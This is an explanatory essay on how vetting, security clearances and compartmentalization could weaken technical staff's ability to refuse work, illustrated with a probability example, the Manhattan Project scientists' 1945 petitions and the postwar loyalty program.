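# Vetting, security clearances and compartmentalization of technical staff on sensitive projects

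## How vetting, clearances and compartments work, and what they could do to a staff veto

Governments and companies that build dangerous technology control the people who work on it as well as the machines and materials. Vetting means checking a person's history, ties and conduct before or during sensitive work. A security clearance is a government's revocable decision that a person may receive secret information up to a stated level. Compartmentalization means dividing a project so that each group sees only its own part. It rests on the need-to-know rule, under which a cleared person receives only the information their task requires. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, used early forms of all of these. The United States now uses them for secret weapons and intelligence work, and frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, have adopted some of them.

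Vetting, clearances and compartments are usually meant to reduce the insider threat, the risk that someone with authorized access steals, leaks or sabotages. That person may be a spy who passes secrets to a foreign power or a leaker who discloses them to the public or the press. There is less evidence that these tools work than their age suggests. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on insider risk from people and AI systems, write that many established practices in the field have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence".

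Some projects depend on a small number of engineers and scientists who can't be replaced quickly. If enough of them refuse to work, the project stops or its managers have to change it. This gives the staff a collective technical veto. Rulers could use the same tools to pick staff unlikely to object and to keep them from learning what they are building, which might take that veto away.

A few related controls work alongside vetting, clearances and compartments. The two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present or agree before anyone can do a sensitive act. The US uses a personnel reliability program to certify, monitor and remove people who handle nuclear weapons. In China, Communist Party members inside a company or other workplace form a Party cell. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's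 own country.

### Vetting

Everyone who works for the US government goes through some vetting, including contractors and soldiers. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, a guide from the research organization RAND, set out up to six steps:

1. An employer makes a conditional job offer and, where the job needs a clearance, a government agency sponsors the applicant.
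2. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire and may give fingerprints.
3. Officials do an initial screening, and sometimes grant an interim clearance.
4. Investigators check records and, for many jobs, interview the applicant.
5. An adjudicator, who is a different official from the investigator, decides whether the person is eligible.
6. The agency enrolls the person in continuous vetting: automated, ongoing checks that replace a fresh investigation every five or ten years.

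Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own initiative. An agency has to want the person for a particular job, and with narrow exceptions the person has to be a US citizen.

Applicants give up a good deal of privacy. *Executive Order 12968* (Clinton, 1995), which set the basic rules for access to classified information, required cleared people to consent to the government seeing their bank records, credit reports and records of foreign travel. The consent lasts three years after their access ends, though investigators may use it only on stated grounds, such as unexplained wealth.

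The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency does about 95 percent of the investigations, while most agencies adjudicate their own employees, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office. The audit also checked 305 statistics that officials used to oversee the system and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. Of the statistics on speed, 86 percent were wrong, and much of what agencies told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated how long a clearance takes. This matters for a veto because clearing a newcomer adds to the time it takes to replace someone who refuses.

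### The clearance decision

The US classifies secrets at three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage their disclosure would do. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear weapons design, has its own access categories, L and Q. Under a reform that began in 2018, a middle tier of background investigation covers Confidential, Secret and L, and a high tier covers Top Secret, Q and "sensitive compartmented information", which is intelligence material with extra access restrictions.

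At every level the adjudicator applies the same test. It is in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which officials know as SEAD 4. (The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, acting as the head of the clearance system.) The Department of Energy applies SEAD 4 too, in place of the earlier government-wide guidelines, first issued in 1997, so a bomb designer and a Pentagon programmer face the same standard. It has thirteen guidelines:

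| Guideline | What worries the adjudicator |
| --- | --- |
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for sabotage, espionage, terrorism or the use of force or illegal means against government |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, contacts or property abroad that could divide loyalty or expose the person to pressure |
| C. Foreign preference | Acting for another country against US interests, or hiding a foreign passport |
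| D. Sexual behavior | Crimes, poor judgment or exposure to blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Lying, rule-breaking, or refusing to cooperate with the vetting itself |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, or wealth with no known source |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drinking that impairs judgment |
| H. Drug involvement | Illegal use or misuse of drugs |
| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgment or reliability |
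| J. Criminal conduct | Offenses, with or without a conviction |
| K. Handling protected information | Careless or deliberate breaches of secrecy rules |
| L. Outside activities | Work or volunteering that conflicts with security duties |
| M. Use of information technology | Breaking into or misusing computer systems |

Very little on the list disqualifies a person automatically; current illegal drug use is the main exception. The adjudicator weighs the "whole person", including how serious and how recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time and whether they reported it themselves. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must resolve it in favor of national security. Since very few cleared people spy or leak, a screen like this will flag many harmless people for each dangerous one.

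None of the thirteen guidelines in SEAD 4, which the United States uses to judge whether people can be trusted with secrets, mentions objection to the work. On paper, an engineer who thinks a weapon immoral, says so and resigns has done nothing the guidelines list as a concern. Guideline A comes closest, but it covers sympathy with groups that try to stop officials from doing their duties only when those groups use violence or other illegal or unconstitutional means.

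I would not lean on that too heavily, though.

Several other guidelines could be used against an objector who starts to organize. Guideline L counts volunteering for any organization, foreign or domestic, that discusses or publishes on defense or protected technology as a security concern, which would describe most arms control groups. Guideline K covers attempts to see information outside one's need-to-know, so an engineer who tries to find out what a project is for is already at risk. Guideline E includes "disruptive" behavior, and an adjudicator could stretch that word to fit a work stoppage. Self-selection probably matters more than any of this, because people who dislike secret weapons work mostly don't apply for it.

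A person who loses a clearance has some protection. Under Clinton's order, the agency must give them a written explanation and, where the law permits, access to the documents behind the decision. They can reply, appear in person, and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. But the agency head can take over the appeal and make the final decision, or skip these steps on national security grounds.

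An agency can also remove an employee without revoking their clearance, by finding that they no longer have a "need for access". That finding is discretionary and conclusive. The employee keeps a clean record but has no appeal under the order. A manager who wants an objector off a project would therefore have little reason to attempt a revocation.

### Need-to-know and compartments

A security clearance is a finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information, but it does not by itself grant that access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which President Clinton defined as a determination that someone "requires access to specific classified information" to carry out a lawful government function.

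Whoever already holds the information makes that determination. This is often a colleague at the next desk, who must check that the person asking is eligible and challenge requests that seem unfounded. Staff therefore apply the rule through thousands of small decisions, and two engineers with identical clearances may be unable to discuss their work with each other.

For the most sensitive projects, officials can set up a special access program with its own list of approved people and stricter entry rules than the classification level alone would require. People not on the list may not know the program exists. These compartments limit what any one spy can steal, and also what any one engineer can understand. An engineer who designs a guidance component may never learn which weapon it steers or who the weapon is for.

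### Why rulers need their engineers

The idea that staff could hold a veto comes from a broader theory of power. Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action, Part 1* (1973) that political power comes from sources within society that people can cut off by withdrawing their cooperation. His *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) lists six: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favor obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish, which itself depends on police and soldiers agreeing to carry out the punishment.

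Engineers supply the skills and knowledge a project needs. Sharp was writing about whole populations, and a technical staff is much smaller. A few dozen refusals may be enough to stop a project, whereas a dictator might survive a strike by thousands. But a few dozen people are also easier to watch, pay off or replace.

Sharp was clear that dependence alone gives people no power. The refusal has to be widespread, and it has to last through punishment. Without independent organization, he wrote, subjects "can be dealt with one by one". For a technical staff, this comes down to five conditions, and the tools act on each of them differently:

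- Enough of the staff know what they are building. Compartments attack this directly.
- Enough of those who know object to it. Vetting acts here, by shaping who gets in. Compartments may help too. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a review essay by Brian Martin, includes "zones of indifference" among Sharp's reasons why people obey, and a component with no visible purpose falls easily into such a zone.
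- The objectors can find each other. Compartments keep them apart, and Clinton's order tells cleared employees to report anything that raises doubts about a colleague's eligibility. An engineer who sounds out the next desk about a refusal has to consider who might pass it on.
- Managers cannot replace them in time. Here the clearance system partly works against the rulers, as discussed below.
- They can afford to refuse. Agencies record clearance decisions in shared databases, so a revocation can follow an engineer from one cleared employer to the next. The threat is greatest for people whose whole career has been in secret work.

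A clearance requirement shrinks the pool of possible replacements and delays their arrival, by several months or longer according to Walsh and colleagues. That gives existing staff more leverage than they would have on an open project. Governments have ways around the delay. Agencies accept each other's clearances, people who left government service within the past two years can often return without a new investigation, and in exceptional circumstances an agency can grant temporary access while the investigation runs. The Security Executive Agent also allows waivers for people who would normally fail, if the benefit clearly outweighs the concern, so a scientist with rare skills may be cleared despite a troubling record. The requirement gives staff little extra leverage if the state has many idle cleared engineers in the right specialty, and AI systems able to do the engineers' work could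 remove that leverage altogether. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives a similar warning about government and military staff.

Timing also matters. If five engineers walk out on the same morning, the project may stop. If managers spot the same five early and move them off the project one at a time over two years, they can replace each engineer before moving the next.

### An illustration with 20 engineers

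A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how strongly the tools might affect a staff veto. Suppose a project has 20 key engineers and cannot continue if 5 or more refuse. Each engineer refuses with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a veto is then the sum of C(20,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(20−k) for k from 5 to 20, where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k engineers out of 20.

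With p = 0.3, the chance of a veto is about 76%. If screening cuts p to 0.1, the chance drops to about 4%. The drop is steep because the expected number of refusals falls from 6, just above the threshold, to 2, well below it. Weaker screening that cuts p to 0.2 roughly halves the chance of a veto, to 37%.

Compartments can weaken the veto just as much without changing anyone's mind. If each engineer has only a one-in-three chance of knowing what the project is for, and only those who know might refuse, p again falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the veto chance to 4%. Ready replacements also help the rulers, but less. With three substitutes, it takes 8 refusals to stop the project, and the chance of that at p = 0.3 is 23%.

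Unlike a veto, a leak needs only one person. Its chance is 1 − (1−p)^20, which is still about 88% at p = 0.1. This probably overstates the risk, because it assumes that people are as willing to leak as to refuse, and leaking secrets is usually a crime while resigning is not. Even if each engineer's chance of leaking is only 0.01, the chance of at least one leak is 18%, several times the chance of a veto after screening. Tools that nearly eliminate the veto can therefore leave a project quite exposed to leaks.

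The results depend heavily on the assumption that engineers decide independently. Real engineers read the same news and talk to each other, so their choices are correlated. Suppose there is a 60% chance of some alarming event, such as the use of the technology against civilians. If it happens, each engineer refuses with probability 0.5; otherwise nobody refuses. The last column again assumes that people leak as readily as they refuse.

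| Case | Average chance that one engineer refuses | Chance of a veto | Chance of a leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, no screening | 0.3 | 76% | over 99% |
| Independent, with screening | 0.1 | 4% | 88% |
| Shared alarm, no screening | 0.3 | 60% | 60% |
| Shared alarm, with screening (each then refuses with probability 1/6) | 0.1 | 14% | 58% |
| All 20 decide as one, no screening | 0.3 | 30% | 30% |
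| All 20 decide as one, with screening | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |

Correlation between staff members' objections makes a veto less likely when objection is common, but more likely when it is rare. Five members of a screened staff will almost never object independently at the same time, but one shocking event might lead all five to object at once. This gives rulers a reason to keep compartments even after careful vetting. If news and discussion stay within small groups, the chance of a veto falls back towards 4%.

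## The Manhattan Project: divided knowledge and the scientists' petition of 1945

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army from 1942, and he divided the work so that few of the people doing it could see the whole. In the summer of 1945, scientists who did know what they were building tried to influence how the government would use it. About 150 of them signed petitions, but none reached President Truman. Los Alamos, the laboratory with the freest internal discussion, produced almost no protest, which suggests that compartmentalization does not explain why the scientists failed.

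### How Groves divided the work

Compartmentalization predated Groves. The civilian committee that took over uranium research in June 1940 required strict compartmentalization in its laboratories, and the Army then extended it to nearly everything. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history, describes how the Army put the need-to-know rule into practice. Managers put employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. They split up plant blueprints so that no single reader learned much, had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and spread orders for raw materials among many suppliers.

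The project also restricted travel and communication between its sites. Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory worked on reactors and plutonium, Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. Nobody could travel between them without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In June 1943 Groves met Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, to settle what information their laboratories could exchange. They named the individuals who could exchange data and ruled out some subjects, including weapons and the project's timetable. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago.

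Groves applied the same rule to Congress. In 1944, when the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the following year, they briefed a few congressional leaders and told almost no other members. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to oppose the budget in public unless someone told him what it was for. The War Department refused, and Engel backed down in return for a promised visit to some outlying installations. Secrecy thus protected the project from a political veto as well as from spies. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Documents from Restricted Data* that Congress could have cut off the project's money, whereas German knowledge of the project probably couldn't have stopped it.

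### What the production workers knew

Most production workers did not know exactly what their plant made. At Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium isotopes with large magnets, managers also gave employees a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Many of the machine operators were young women just out of high school. Managers told them only that the work was vital to the war effort, according to the Department of Energy's *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"* (2018).

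Some of them might have objected. Ruth Hiddleston learned what she had worked on only after the bombing. "I didn't much like that idea that I had a part in it," she said in recollections published by the National Park Service, though she added that somebody had to do it.

The operators were also easy to replace. Y-12's *Both construction and operations continue to increase* recounts that only people with a doctorate in physics or a master's degree in engineering had run the machines at Berkeley, where physicists developed them, and that the managers at Oak Ridge weren't sure anyone else could. The young women then beat a group of scientists in a contest at the same task. The project had simplified the job until a school leaver could learn it, which removed whatever leverage the operators might have had, even if they had all known about the bomb.

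### Clearing scientists the project needed

Physicists were much harder to replace, and officials bent the vetting rules for them. In early 1942 the Navy refused to clear Compton because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Vannevar Bush, who then ran the government's wartime research office, overrode the refusal. According to Wellerstein, Bush reasoned that physicists were already speculating about fission, so it might be safer to bring a doubtful one into the project, under a secrecy oath and observation, than to leave him free to talk. Bush thought the government might eventually have to do this with "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject.

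Oppenheimer was harder to clear because he had given money to Communist-supported causes, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Party members. In June 1943 Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, a counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Party. Pash nonetheless recommended keeping him, warning him and assigning him bodyguards who would also watch him. He thought Oppenheimer would cooperate to protect "his own future and reputation". Groves testified at Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing that his security officers "could not and would not clear him" (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Groves himself cleared Oppenheimer in July 1943 because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project".

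The project was stricter with people it needed less. When investigators identified employees of the Berkeley Radiation Laboratory who were passing information to the Soviet Union, the laboratory fired them, and the Army drafted those it could into harmless posts where officers could watch them. Groves generally weighed each person's risk against their contribution, with speed as his overriding concern. This policy probably left in place most of the senior scientists who were likely to object. Having signed petitions before is a reasonable predictor of signing another, but the project needed these scientists too much to screen them out on that basis.

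### Why Los Alamos was different

Groves originally wanted the Los Alamos scientists to be commissioned as officers under military discipline. Many of the scientists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected strongly, and Groves backed down, though he reserved the right to impose military discipline later, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. This looks like the project's clearest case of scientists collectively refusing a demand and succeeding. They had not yet joined, Groves could not staff the laboratory without them, and their request did not threaten the bomb's development.

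Scientists who refused on their own achieved less. Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist whom Oppenheimer had chosen as his deputy, resigned in April 1943 after about a month. He complained that compartmentalization meant working "with three hands tied behind your back". Robert Seidel, in *Here's your damned organization chart*, writes that Oppenheimer never managed to replace him. Scientists took over much of the administration and did it less efficiently, but the laboratory kept going.

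Oppenheimer then won much of what Condon had wanted. In May 1943, at the suggestion of the physicist Hans Bethe, the laboratory started a weekly colloquium where scientists discussed each other's technical problems. Groves called it a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the work would better understand why it had to stay secret, and that the meetings were good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientific staff but not technicians, and by banning discussion of production schedules or engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge.

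The price was a tighter outer fence. Censors read personal mail from December 1943, security staff monitored some long-distance calls, and until the fall of 1944 residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies. (The fence did not stop Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass from passing secrets to the Soviet Union.)

### Secrecy against speed

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He also thought it made people more productive by getting them to "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity at the Army's expense.

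Many scientists thought compartmentalization slowed the work badly. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had helped start the American bomb effort in 1939, told Congress after the war that the project could have had the bomb 18 months earlier. He said nobody realized that enough light uranium could be produced for bombs, because the two relevant facts were held in different compartments. The 18-month figure is hard to check, and Szilard was not a neutral witness. In an interview held by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves recalled an early warning that Szilard would resent Army control.

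Some people who were not hostile to Groves also objected to the restrictions. Compton, who admired him, suggested in December 1942 freeing more senior people from them, and Groves's own scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the 1943 rules for Chicago and Los Alamos were too strict. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate at the Met Lab, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had to be unrelenting, but said that "precious time" had been lost as a result. The restrictions seem likely to have caused some delay, though nobody has established how much.

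If Szilard's figure were right, the bomb would have been ready around the start of 1944 without the delay. Germany was still fighting then, so the petitioners of 1945 would not have had their main reason for objecting.

### From Rotblat to the Franck Report

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project in late 1944. Few others there questioned whether to continue, according to *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002), although Germany was close to defeat and they knew Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. Richard Feynman later admitted that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. In March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb, and Groves replied that he had heard no rumors of it.

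The Met Lab had solved its major problems by then, and its staff had time to think about what came next. Younger scientists organized seminars on the bomb's consequences, despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes. One of them, John Simpson, recalled not knowing that senior colleagues such as Franck and Szilard were already discussing the same questions. To reach the President directly, Szilard got Albert Einstein to write to Roosevelt, who died on April 12 with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then took his memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage.

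On June 1 the Interim Committee, the small group advising Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Accounts differ on whether the Chicago scientists knew of this recommendation. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says they organized after Compton reported it to them, whereas Byers thinks Compton told them about the committee but not what it had recommended.

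Franck and six colleagues finished the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (Franck, Szilard, Seaborg et al., 1945) on June 11. The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it. The report argued that the bomb could not remain America's "secret weapon". The scientists expected a surprise attack on Japan to reduce public support for the United States abroad, start an arms race and make international control much harder to agree. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area first. *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) recounts that they also thought the military gain from using it on Japan would probably be small.

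Compton forwarded the report to Stimson the next day with a covering memo. Byers reads the memo as Compton's invitation to Stimson not to take the report too seriously. A panel of four scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, answered within days that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

### The petitions

Szilard then sought many signatures for a petition to Truman. The first version, dated July 3, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war. *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* records that 59 people at Chicago signed it. Szilard also sent copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In the *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he pointed out that many people condemned ordinary Germans for staying silent about Nazi crimes, and argued that the project's scientists would have less excuse. On the same day, Groves wrote to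 Winston Churchill's science adviser to look for evidence he could use against Szilard, in a letter published as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*.

Szilard softened the text to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was dated July 17, the day after the first nuclear test. It opposed using the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Even then, it asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard had 69 co-signers, though other counts of the Chicago signatures are 67 or 68.

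At Oak Ridge, at least 67 scientists signed a separate text calling for a demonstration. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Howard Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge himself, worked out the totals decades later from the government's file. He counted about 152 signatures in all, including 18 on a petition of July 13. There might have been more if the military had not stopped circulation at Oak Ridge on the ground that the petition revealed that a usable bomb was close.

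Szilard's petition gathered no signatures at Los Alamos. The physicist Edward Teller had a copy but did not circulate it. Gest concludes that Oppenheimer talked him out of it, though some accounts say Oppenheimer forbade it outright. Teller later said he was ashamed of having given in. But in his letter to Szilard at the time, he wrote that it was not his place to object, and that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" if it convinced people that the next war would be fatal.

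Szilard wanted the petition to go straight to Truman, but colleagues pressed him to use official channels. He reluctantly gave it to Compton on July 19, in an envelope meant for the President. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves. Nichols sent it to Groves on July 25 and recommended forwarding it to the President, as a way to "control the individual activities of the various scientists". Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on August 1, five days before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima. Truman was still in Europe for the Potsdam conference, and Stimson's assistant put the petition in the secret file.

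In a 1946 memo, a War Department officer wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists could express their views through the panel at the time. But the panel's four members had rejected the Franck Report.

### The Chicago poll

Compton also had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the Met Lab in July. Eight section chiefs showed the options to staff individually, and each person put a number in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled.

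| Option, shortened | Votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the US before Japanese representatives, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Demonstrate the weapon publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
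| 5. Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The ballot referred to "any new weapons that may develop", according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists We Might Not Need to Observe Hiroshima Day*, and did not mention atomic bombs. The date of the vote is uncertain because Daniels gave it as Thursday, July 18, but July 18 was a Wednesday. The vote may have been held before or after the first test.

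The dispute is over option 2, because a "military demonstration in Japan" might mean bombing a naval base or an empty field. Nichols added options 1 and 2 and concluded that 61 percent favored military use, while *U.S. News & World Report* in 1960 added 2 and 3 and found 72 percent for a demonstration first. Both totals include the 69 people who chose option 2. The magazine's reading fits the wording better, because option 2 contrasts the demonstration with "full use" and puts a chance to surrender in between. Even so, the poll does not show that most of the staff opposed using the bomb, since only 19 of the 150, or 13 percent, chose an option that ruled out using it in combat during the war.

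### Did the compartments defeat a veto?

Compartmentalization probably limited dissent among the production workers, who made up most of the workforce, because people who do not know they are making a bomb cannot refuse to make one. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) argues that it also limited the number of people who could sign the petition.

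The explanation works less well for the scientists. Gest, whose group had moved to Oak Ridge from Chicago in 1943, dismisses the idea that only a few top people knew the purpose as "ridiculous mythology". The explanation fits Los Alamos least. Its scientists knew more about the bomb than anyone, met every week to discuss it, and were still doing work the project needed in 1945. If ignorance had been the main obstacle to protest, the protest should have been strongest there. One possible reason for the difference is that the Chicago scientists had time to reflect while those at Los Alamos were racing to finish. Another is Oppenheimer's personal influence.

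Compartmentalization hurt the scientists in two less obvious ways. Because the sites were kept separate, the petition's fate at Los Alamos depended largely on Teller, and when he dropped it nobody else took it up. The Chicago scientists also could not tell how long they had, because sites were not allowed to share timetables. Szilard worked out that a test was close only because the Army suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. With better information he might have started months earlier.

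An earlier petition would still have needed people willing to stop work, and there is little evidence that such people existed. The July 17 petition said that atomic attacks might be effective and that the war had to end quickly, and it did not threaten a strike. If each of the 20 engineers in the earlier illustration had a 13 percent chance of refusing, matching the poll result, the chance of a veto would be about 10 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because voting for an option in a poll is much easier than walking out in wartime.

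The signers also had little leverage. The Met Lab had largely finished its part of the project. Of the 70 Chicago signers, 20 were research assistants or had "junior" in their job titles, and at least 12 worked in biology or health. A walkout by the signers in July would probably not have delayed the bomb. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw even the scientists' crucial work as one of many components the project depended on. The scientists had much more leverage in 1943, as the argument over uniforms showed, but most of them then feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

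Getting the petition to Truman would not have changed much either. Ralph Bard, the only Interim Committee member to dissent from using the bomb without warning, resigned as Under Secretary of the Navy and told Truman in person that invading Japan would be unnecessary. Truman later told an aide that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Gest never seriously expected the petition to do more than influence the choice of targets, and Szilard said in 1960 that he had mainly wanted to put the scientists on record.

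Groves kept that record closed for 13 years. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after Hiroshima, Groves had it classified as secret. An officer wrote to Szilard that he could only guess at the reason, but assumed it was that readers might conclude dissension had slowed the work. Officials also listed the Chicago signers as "Important" or "Not Important", often with the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the signers' job titles alongside Szilard's text, concludes that the lists were for retaliation, which is plausible but not proven. Few signers worked on weapons after the war. Many could not get a clearance and others still objected to the work, so it is hard to tell how many the government pushed out and how many had already decided to leave.

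## The Truman loyalty program and the Oppenheimer case

After the war, the US government extended vetting from secret projects to its whole civilian workforce. Over the next decade it drove several prominent scientists out of secret work or out of the country. The best known is J. Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his clearance in 1954 after a security board criticized him for showing too little enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. Most of the evidence against him was already in the Army's files when General Groves cleared him in 1943, but by 1954 the government needed him much less.

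### Three standards in six years

President Truman signed *Executive Order 9835* (Truman, 1947) on March 21, 1947. It covered every civilian employee and applicant, more than two million people. Agencies sent the names of their staff to the FBI, which checked them against its files. For applicants, investigators also consulted police, schools, former employers and the files of the House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC), which looked for Communists. Damaging information about an applicant's loyalty led to a full field investigation.

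A loyalty board of at least three officials from the employee's own agency heard the case. The employee could bring a lawyer and witnesses, and could appeal to the agency head and then to a central Loyalty Review Board, which could only advise.

Two features made the charges hard to answer. The attorney general drew up a list of organizations he considered totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive, and a board could count even "sympathetic association" with one of them as evidence of disloyalty. The FBI could also withhold the names of its informants, so even the board might not know who had accused the employee. According to the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*, past involvement in protests or strikes could be grounds for investigation. The order did not mention refusing to work on a weapon.

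At first a board could dismiss a person only if it had "reasonable grounds" for believing that they were disloyal. In April 1951, *Executive Order 10241* (Truman, 1951) lowered the standard to "reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty. A board that saw a 20 percent chance that someone was disloyal would probably have kept them under the first standard but could have dismissed them under the second.

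Eisenhower replaced Truman's loyalty program in April 1953 with Executive Order 10450, *Security Requirements for Government Employment*. Agencies now had to ensure that employing each person was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". Besides loyalty, they had to consider drinking, "sexual perversion" (which officials used against gay employees) and anything that might expose a person to pressure. The order abolished the central appeal board and required agencies to reopen cases they had settled under a weaker standard.

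Most bomb scientists came under a separate system. Los Alamos staff worked for the University of California under contract, so they were not federal employees. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over from the Manhattan Project, cleared them under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act required the AEC to judge "character, associations, and loyalty", so it could deny clearance to a loyal person because of their friends.

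### Counting the losses

Truman's loyalty program screened millions of people but led to few dismissals. Under his order, the FBI checked about 4.7 million names and carried out about 26,000 full investigations. Agencies dismissed or refused to hire about 560 people on loyalty grounds, while more than 6,000 resigned or withdrew their applications before a decision. For the longer period from 1947 to 1956, historians often cite about 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations.

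Nobody knows how many of those who resigned did so because of the program. Some left to avoid a hearing, and others were changing jobs anyway. The Eisenhower administration added to the confusion by announcing 1,456 departures of "security risks" in October 1953 and more than 2,200 the following January. Critics objected that these totals mixed suspected subversives with heavy drinkers and people who had resigned without knowing they had a file. The federal totals also leave out contractors' employees, including most weapons scientists.

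Seth Richardson, who chaired the Loyalty Review Board, told a Senate subcommittee in 1950 that the program had not found a single case of espionage. Defenders of the program reply that the danger was real, since Klaus Fuchs and other Soviet spies had worked inside the bomb project. Those cases are a good reason to vet people with access to weapons secrets, but a weaker reason to investigate every clerk.

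### Condon, Peters, Berkeley and Qian

Edward Condon, who had left Los Alamos in 1943 over compartmentalization, ran the National Bureau of Standards after the war. In March 1948 a HUAC subcommittee called him one of the weakest links in the country's atomic security. The Commerce Department's loyalty board had cleared him days earlier, the AEC cleared him that July, and Truman refused to give Congress his loyalty file. Condon moved to Corning Glass Works in 1951. The Navy cleared him for Corning's military work in 1954, then suspended the clearance within days of the news becoming public. Although no completed review had gone against him, he withdrew his application and gave up his post as research director rather than face another.

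Defending an accused colleague was also risky for a cleared scientist. In 1949 Oppenheimer told a closed session of HUAC about the Communist activities of Bernard Peters, a former student who taught physics at the University of Rochester, and a local newspaper printed a summary. Condon, Hans Bethe and others protested. Oppenheimer then wrote to the newspaper because he believed that political views should not cost a scientist a teaching job, according to the AEC commissioner Henry Smyth in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Smyth, 1954). Five years later the AEC counted that letter as evidence of bad character. The security board that heard Oppenheimer's case also criticized his willingness to support Condon when Condon's loyalty was investigated, according to Time's *A Matter of Character*.

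In 1949 the University of California's governing board, the Regents, required staff to swear that they were not Communists. Hundreds refused at first, but most signed as deadlines passed and the Regents threatened dismissal. In August 1950 the Regents fired the 31 faculty members who still refused, although nobody had shown that any of them was a Communist. The state supreme court ordered their reinstatement in 1952, on the narrow ground that a state oath had superseded the university's.

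Berkeley lost several theoretical physicists in the dispute, including Gian Carlo Wick, who refused to sign, and Geoffrey Chew, who resigned. Their departures hurt the physics department, but the university continued its weapons work and opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore, in 1952.

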